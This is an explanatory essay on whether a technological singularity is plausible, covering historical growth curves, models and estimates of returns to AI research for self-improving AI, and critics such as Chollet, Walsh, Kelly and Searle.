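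| Years before the chart | Years to the next milestone | Date on the 1800 chart | Date on the 2000 chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 800 | 200 | 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 1000 | 1200 |
| 400 | 200 | 1400 | 1600 |
| 200 | 100 | 1600 | 1800 |
| 100 | 50 | 1700 | 1900 |
| 50 | 25 | 1750 | 1950 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 1775 | 1975 |

The chart shows only the first two columns, so both historians draw the same straight line. If they continue it, the gaps between milestones shrink to 6.25 years, then about 3, then about 1.5. Infinitely many milestones converge on the year each historian drew the line, 1800 for one and 2000 for the other.

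Kelly overstated his point, though, because his example depends on the two historians choosing different events. If the historian in 1800 used the later list, his milestones would be 1,400, 600 and 200 years old, followed by gaps of 800, 400 and 200 years. On logarithmic axes, those points bend away from a straight line. So a fixed set of accelerating events would not look the same from every century. To distinguish real acceleration from selective memory, researchers would need lists that people actually compiled in 1800.

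Kevin Drum, in the *Washington Monthly* (2005), had already extended Kurzweil's line to the present and asked why the singularity was still 40 years away instead of imminent. Kurzweil replied to both critics that nobody can validly extend a line whose time axis is logarithmic. He was right, because successive steps along that axis go from ten years ago to one year ago to a tenth of a year ago and never reach the future. But this also means that the "Countdown to Singularity" chart can't show when a singularity will happen. Kurzweil told Kelly that the charts were meant only to show past acceleration. The forecast for 2045 therefore has to rest on the cost of computing and on his assumptions about brains and software.

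Modis drew a testable prediction from the milestones. If their exponential pattern continued, 2025 would bring more of them than the entire twentieth century. His milestones for that century include modern physics, nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. People judge milestones better in hindsight, but it is hard to believe they will ever count more in 2025 than in that whole century. Modis preferred an S-curve, which put the peak rate of change around 1990, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*.

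### The population curve that ended on a Friday

In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois published a growth curve that, unlike Kurzweil's, reaches infinity on a particular date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a formula to them, in which N is the number of people and t is the year:

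N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The divisor reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Two weeks later, Science News used the date in a headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

The formula was based on a serious idea about human cooperation. Crowding usually slows the growth of an animal population because its members compete for food. But humans can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and colleagues supposed that a larger population would be better at mastering nature and would grow at a faster percentage rate. The formula's exponent is so close to 1 that doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate, which is the condition for hyperbolic growth. They thought technology would keep up with population growth, so people would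 be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

The formula fit the data well, with a typical error of about 7%. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
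|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades, the real population was higher than the doomsday formula predicted. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that it was still higher in 1994. The formula gives about 1.7 trillion people by early October 2026 and no value on 13 November. The real population on that date will be about 8.3 billion.

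The formula's failure appears much earlier in the growth rate than in the totals. For the formula to hold, population would have had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and more than 15% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Alexander's *1960* (2019) explains the old pattern as a loop in which more people produced more technology and better technology supported more people. The second half of the loop stopped working when people who could afford more children began having fewer. Alexander suggests that AI might restart the loop by letting people turn money into researchers without waiting for children to grow up.

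Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just over two children. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Women now have about 2.2 children on average, and most countries got there without any such mechanism.

The paper also gave some reason to doubt the formula outside the period it fitted. Extended backward, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. The paper presented this result as entertainment and said that its assumption about communication must fail that far back. The assumption could also fail in the future, and it did within a few years.

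### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted similar historical data, two million years of estimated world output, with three successive modes of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred before a much faster one replaced it.

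The move to farming multiplied the economy's growth rate by about 280, and the move to industry multiplied it by about 60. If another transition increased growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. The model also gives a rough idea of when this might happen. Growing a few hundredfold takes about eight doublings, or 120 years at the industrial rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, thought the industrial mode had already lasted about a century, so a new one might begin within about 50 years.

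These numbers are fragile because Hanson had only two past transitions to work from, and he found that they differed, with industry arriving more smoothly than farming had. His estimate of the next doubling time also changed, from between one month and four years in 1998 to days by 2000. The model doesn't explain what would cause a third transition or show that there will be one. It also doesn't predict that growth will become infinite, because growth within each mode is exponential.

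Recent history fits the staircase better than the hyperbola. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doubling times of world output since the year 0, which fell from 1,000 years to 600, 200, 100, 40 and then 15 for the doubling that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, calculates that output doubled again between 2000 and 2019. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that growth over the past half-century has lagged far behind the long-run acceleration. Fifty years without acceleration are hard to reconcile with a smooth hyperbola, but Hanson's model includes long stretches of steady growth. This also makes his model hard to refute before the next jump is overdue.

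The population and output curves are not independent evidence either. Hanson used a series built by the economist Brad DeLong, who estimated output in the distant past from population figures and crude guesses about income per person. Much of the ancient growth in "output" is therefore growth in estimated population. One modeler of long-run growth, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, thought the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might offer no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

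Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* quotes a passage in which Hanson expects a dramatic change within a century only if the model of successive modes is right and the next transition resembles the earlier ones. Farming and industry both sped up growth enormously, so a third acceleration would have precedents. Whether AI could cause one depends on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next, which curves of past population or output don't measure.

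## Under what conditions would self-improving AI run away?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion didn't explain what would keep the explosion going. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers restated it as three premises, one for each of his levels of machine intelligence:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
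3. If there is, superintelligence will follow soon after that.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities. A nuclear war, a ban, or a machine's decision not to build a successor might stop them. Chalmers thought a lack of will was more likely to prevent a singularity than a lack of ability.

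He defended the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on the method. Programmers can usually improve a program soon after it first works, but some ways of producing intelligence don't improve like this. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they can't produce a genius by trying harder. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron has the same problem, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

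### The premise that carries the weight

The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the machine after 49 generations is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. In an example Chalmers gives, the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

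These percentages assume that intelligence has a natural scale. Chalmers admitted that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offered a version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability that helps to reproduce itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as doing science, which rises with the first. The second is needed because an explosion in which AI got better only at writing AI would be of very little interest.

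His evidence for proportionality was thin. He pointed out that Alan Turing's abilities differed only a little from an average person's, yet Turing, unlike the average person, designed a computer. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

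Both objections seem right. Chalmers's fallback was that the thesis need only hold for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. One example doesn't establish this more modest claim either. When Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

Proportionality also doesn't account for how long each generation takes to build. If each generation improves on the last by 10% but takes twice as long to build, progress will soon be too slow to notice. For a runaway to occur, the gains must continue and the time between them must shrink.

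### How quickly the doublings come

In the growth equation from the opening section, AI capability A improves at a rate of k × A^p. Doubling A multiplies this rate by 2^p, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last one. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth is slower than exponential. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if p is above 1, each takes less time than the last.

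Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows the total number of months elapsed if each later doubling takes 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times as long as the one before. These ratios correspond to p values of about 1.32, 1 and 0.74.

| Doublings completed | Growth in A | Months at 0.8 | Months at 1.0 | Months at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 21.6 | 24 | 26.4 |
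| 5 | 32 times | 40.3 | 60 | 89.3 |
| 10 | about a thousand | 53.6 | 120 | 312 |
| 20 | about a million | 59.3 | 240 | 2,240 |
| 30 | about a billion | 59.9 | 360 | 14,183 |

If each doubling of A takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.68, and so on. This series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.8), or 60 months, so the formula gives no finite value for A after five years. At a ratio of 1.0, A has grown 32-fold after five years, and at 1.2 only about 14-fold. A billionfold increase at 1.2 takes almost 1,200 years.

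The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After two doublings, the fastest is less than five months ahead of the slowest, and measurements of real AI progress are much less precise than that.

No real process could follow the 0.8 column to the end. The fiftieth doubling would take less than ten minutes and the hundredth less than a hundredth of a second. Nobody could train a new AI system in that time, let alone test one. An infinite rise would also take infinitely many calculations, which a computer with finite energy can't perform. If only the software improves, there is another limit, because any task takes some minimum number of steps.

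Thorstad thinks that physical limits will slow progress long before intelligence could become infinite. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes them harder to cool. Chalmers accepted that physics sets a limit but saw little reason to think that human intelligence is anywhere near it. How high the limit is matters more than whether it exists. If it were a thousand times the starting level and the first doubling took a year, AI would reach it in about four and a half years if each doubling took 0.8 times as long as the one before, in ten years if every doubling took the same time, and in 26 years if each took 1.2 times as long. People would have far less time to adapt in the first case.

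### Returns to research

Nobody can observe p directly, so economists estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research and its software has just doubled in efficiency. The same computers can now run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research, so it takes about 70% of the time. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

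This reasoning assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more general equation, in which software improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is software quality and F is research effort. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as software improves. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The value of r is λ/(1 − φ). When AI supplies the research effort, F rises in proportion to A, so p equals φ + λ. As long as φ is below 1, p is above 1 exactly when r is. With no duplication (λ = 1), the three cases in the table correspond to values of r of about 1.47, 1 and 0.79.

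The usual objection is that research keeps getting harder. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which found that the productivity of semiconductor research, measured as progress relative to research effort, fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept Moore's Law going only by putting vastly more money and people into research.

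Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as human researchers, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking. This is true, but in a self-improving system each discovery also increases the capacity for further research. A runaway depends on whether that capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Bloom's figures for chips show that a steep fall in research productivity doesn't rule out a runaway. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose about eighteenfold over the same period, which is a little over four doublings. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, well above the threshold of 1. This ratio isn't an estimate of r for AI, since chips aren't software and chipmakers need factories as well as ideas.

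Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the test to AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagined AI systems that could do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. To estimate whether progress would then accelerate, they compared how fast software had been improving in several fields with how fast the number of human researchers had been growing. If efficiency tripled every year while research effort doubled, for example, r would be about 1.6. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. If so, fully automated research might produce far more advanced AI within months.

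Other researchers have used similar methods. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also considers how far software is from its ultimate limits. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these results with its own.

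| Estimate of r | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several software fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

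Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. The estimates also aren't independent, because both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same earlier work, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. And all of them describe a period when people did most of the research and had more computing power every year. If the extra computing power caused some of the progress, adding researchers alone will achieve less than these estimates imply.

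### Tasks that only people can do

The simple version of r treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, finds this implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on them. A runaway requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. Improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so the number of AI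 researchers never grows.

The tasks left to people limit research, even with unlimited computing power. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the limit is (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the people could achieve without AI, where σ measures how easily more of one kind of research can make up for less of another. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks can multiply research by at most 6, and AI that can do 90% of them by at most about 370.

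Thorstad makes a similar argument but gets a much lower ceiling. He notes that if nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm get faster and the rest don't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's formula gives the same answer for 90% automation when σ is zero, which means that no amount of one kind of work can make up for another. That assumption holds for steps in a fixed program but is probably too strict for a research team, which can change its plans to do more of the work that has become faster.

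Tadepalli estimated the capability side using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He combined the growth of these horizons with data on how long different tasks take people, and credited a little under half of that growth to better software rather than more computing power. He estimated a return of 3.45, far above the required 1, although his range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

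Efficiency is much closer to the threshold for a runaway. He estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. This gives his r of 1.07. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, a runaway occurred in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of a runaway, because it reflects the ranges he chose and data from a period before AI did much of the research.

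His more useful finding is that the answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. The fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced no runaways, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would do more to settle the question than better measurements of everything else in the model combined.

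### Can more researchers make up for fixed computing power?

Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, which could matter a great deal. If a laboratory has enough computers for a hundred large experiments a year, a million AI researchers could choose those experiments much more carefully but couldn't run more.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers and computing power can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should use more computing power per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. In their basic model, each 1% rise in relative wages went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee, which suggests that extra researchers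 could largely make up for a shortage of computing power.

In a second model, Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI systems. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A runaway on fixed computers would then require φ above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could start a runaway without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

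Eth and Davidson see a way around the bottleneck. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same computers might run more and more of them. This works if experiments of a fixed standard stay informative. It fails in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because the same advances also raise the standard a useful experiment must meet. The dispute is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which a laboratory could test directly.

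The data can't settle the question because laboratories don't publish how much computing power they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if it changed.

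### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, tried to determine whether current AI already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much software improves in response to more research, how much research output rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. Progress then speeds up even if the number of people and computers stays fixed.

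They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. They set the first quantity at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimated the third at 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and index scores. For the product to exceed 1, the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

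The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic engineers said that AI makes them about four times as productive. If the 16-point improvement accounts for that whole gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think even that estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-improvement to run away, although it seems to be getting stronger.

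That conclusion is sensitive to their inputs. One estimate they list has software efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, and 9% would exceed it. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. Self-reports are a poor basis for choosing between these figures. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what they spend on each part of research.

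Passing the test once wouldn't guarantee that runaway progress would last. Suppose an AI system spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the system would still need half as much computing power as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until someone found a way to improve the other process. Some algorithms also bring their full benefit only in very large training runs, so software progress might have to wait for more computers.

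More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the additional chips and data that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower than the loop within software alone. But it could eventually relieve shortages that would otherwise stop the software loop.

### How much proof does a runaway need?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more detailed case than Chalmers in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated the speed of progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement, and argued that effort would be high while difficulty stayed low. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad replies that Bostrom's examples show only that some early gains would be easy. For instance, the first computer simulation of a brain would probably leave room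 for quick improvements, but Bostrom conceded that these might soon run into diminishing returns.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

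The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points of advantage multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating climbs steadily. This is Chalmers's problem of scale again. Cunningham and colleagues' test avoids it because the product of their three quantities is the same on any scale of capability.

Thorstad also argues more generally that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In his 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "scientifically implausible". In the published version, he calls them "undersupported", which fits the later estimates better because values of r on both sides of 1 can't justify a confident forecast of a runaway but don't make one implausible.

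His objection is much stronger against a long runaway than a short one. Most believers in the singularity expect machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold gain in A takes ten doublings, and r would have to stay above 1 through nearly all of them for progress to keep accelerating. Existing estimates of r average over past progress, most of it made by human researchers, and can't show where r will begin to fall.

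### From AI research to the wider economy

A runaway in AI research might have little effect on other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI valuable in other work. AI can practice making programs faster on its own because computers can quickly check the results. Many other jobs have no such quick check, so AI might become superhuman at improving software and mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow, at least until some discovery carried over to them.

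Thorstad sets economic versions of the singularity aside as weaker claims that deserve serious consideration. The economist William Nordhaus (2021) tested one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Cheap computing can speed up the whole economy only if it can replace other inputs. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that computers can't improve hold back the rest, much as human-only tasks do in Tadepalli's model. Productivity growth should have been speeding up if an economic singularity were approaching, but Nordhaus found that it wasn't and concluded that the singularity was not near.

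He published before the release of ChatGPT, but later evidence cited by Cunningham and colleagues shows little sign of change so far. In a 2026 study of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

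## What are the main reasons to think it will not happen?

Thorstad and Nordhaus asked how fast machine intelligence could improve and how much difference it would make. Other critics question whether intelligence is something a machine could keep gaining, or whether society could change as a singularity requires. Several based their arguments on things AI could not do at the time, some of which it can now do.

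### The complexity brake

In October 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", arguing that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways they thought it could be achieved: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They concluded that none was likely to succeed by 2045.

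Their main argument concerned the first way. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them on the "complexity brake", their term for how understanding the brain gets harder as knowledge grows, because scientists find more variation the more closely they look. They argued that even a complete map of the brain wouldn't be enough, just as a description of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how it flies. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they allowed that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming".

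Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his book. His main reply was based on the size of the human genome, which holds about 800 million bytes of data and compresses to about 50 million. He estimated that roughly half of the compressed data concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from learning and from a modest number of patterns repeated many times.

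This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit in the brain has a separate design. It doesn't show that the design is easy to understand, because a short program can do things that take years to work out. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argues more directly that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand.

AI developers made most of their progress the third way, by building language models without a theory of the brain. The complexity brake may accurately describe neuroscience, but it has done little to slow AI. Allen and Greaves also wrote in 2011 that AI systems were brittle and could not generalize beyond their narrow specialties, which is no longer true of the best ones. Their forecast could still be right, since 2045 is almost two decades away and experts disagree about whether any current system is as capable as a person.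 Developers are also building networks faster than they can work out in detail how those networks function.

### Bodies, cultures and bottlenecks

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a broader objection in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017). On his website, he says that the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from misunderstanding both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave.

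Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Human intelligence is specialized for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no writing and little to learn from. Even today, the most intelligent people don't have power in proportion to their intelligence. If surroundings limit what a brain can do, a better brain will not achieve much by itself. Chollet added that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person, that civilization as a whole does this, and that future AIs will only contribute to its work.

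Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He pointed out that no person could have worked out Go alone and then beaten its masters, but AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, did so after three days of playing against itself. He also asked why Chollet's reasoning didn't also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees, which have bodies, surroundings and companions too.

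Go is a favorable example for Yudkowsky because a computer can check the results at once, as it can in programming. Drug trials and chip factories give results more slowly. The comparison with chimpanzees supports both sides. Human brains clearly made a large difference, but people with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone built a rocket, so culture mattered a great deal too.

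But an AI trained on humanity's written record gets much of that culture at the start. It doesn't need years of upbringing, and its owners can copy whatever it learns. Chollet was probably right that intelligence depends on culture, but this dependence slows a machine much less than it slows a person.

François Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. In the podcast clip *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agreed that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system usually turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, guessing that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, AI might progress only 50 times faster. Even that would fit 50 years of progress into one year, so AI could still leave people far behind if bottlenecks cancelled most of the speedup.

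### What happened on Chollet's own tests

In 2017 Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Two years later he published the first ARC test, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. The claim and the test are fairly easy to reconcile, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI relative to people, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

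For years, the tests supported Chollet's doubts about language models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that training on ever more data had "plateaued on true generalization". The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts an AI into small turn-based games without instructions, so the AI must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that even the top models scored below 1%, and that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI.

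Performance improved rapidly within half a year. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

The two scores differ because of the "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats this as the main caveat to the higher score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI had already found with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

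The same model did much better in better surroundings, which gives some support to Chollet's 2017 essay. But engineers removed the limit by changing some software. If many limits on AI can be removed this way, they won't hold it back for long.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI has arrived, because closed, predictable puzzles lack the complexity of the real world. The scores also don't test whether bottlenecks would stop runaway AI progress. But they do remove one reason to think the question is remote, the belief that AI cannot adapt to unfamiliar problems. Chollet is now trying to build more adaptable AI at his laboratory, Ndea, which according to The Decoder wants systems as inventive as human programmers that would accelerate science.

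### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Kevin Kelly, who also criticized Kurzweil's milestone chart, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which machines could surpass people. For example, a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do.

Recent AI fits this picture quite well. The newsletter *AI #197* described GPT 6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model when it appeared in late 2026, as more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, which a single intelligence score would not show.

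Yet even if intelligence has no single scale, a machine could overtake people by becoming better at each of the things that matter. Chalmers's more careful version of the intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a single scale either. Calling intelligence "specialized" also rules out little. A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, joked that a self-improving AI would be highly specialized in being a self-improving AI. Kelly's argument does count against claims that machines will be a billion times more intelligent than people, since nobody has said what that would mean.

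Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepted that machines might surpass people but doubted that their intelligence would then grow at a runaway pace. He gave six arguments in "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016), including diminishing returns and Vinge's point that a dog that thinks faster is still a dog.

The first argument is that human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason for progress to speed up sharply when machines reach it. The human level is arbitrary in biological terms, but humans currently do most AI research, so the point at which machines can take over that work is an important threshold for AI.

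Walsh also distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving at it. AlphaGo Zero became superb at Go without getting better at designing Go programs. In 2016 this was a serious gap in the case for an intelligence explosion. Researchers can now try to measure how much AI contributes to improving AI, but it is still uncertain from their estimates whether a runaway would happen.

Walsh's last argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a problem requires a search through every combination of a set of items, and each extra item doubles the number of steps. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, and one a billion times faster only about thirty more. Greater intelligence can't change this if the problem really requires a full search. In practice, people use shortcuts and good approximations, and machines can too. The argument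 gives a reason to expect limits on what a superintelligence could calculate or predict, but no reason to think those limits are close to what humans can do.

### Machines without minds

In his 1980 "Chinese room" argument, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using an English rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program, since, like the person in the room, it only follows rules for handling symbols. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that machines without beliefs or desires could not set out to destroy people.

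Many philosophers reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the person inside doesn't. The singularity doesn't depend on who is right, because Searle himself describes the room's answers as perfect. A room that gave perfect answers to questions about chip design would speed up chip design. Likewise, a chess program can beat someone without wanting to win. The singularity requires machines that do research well, whether or not they are conscious.

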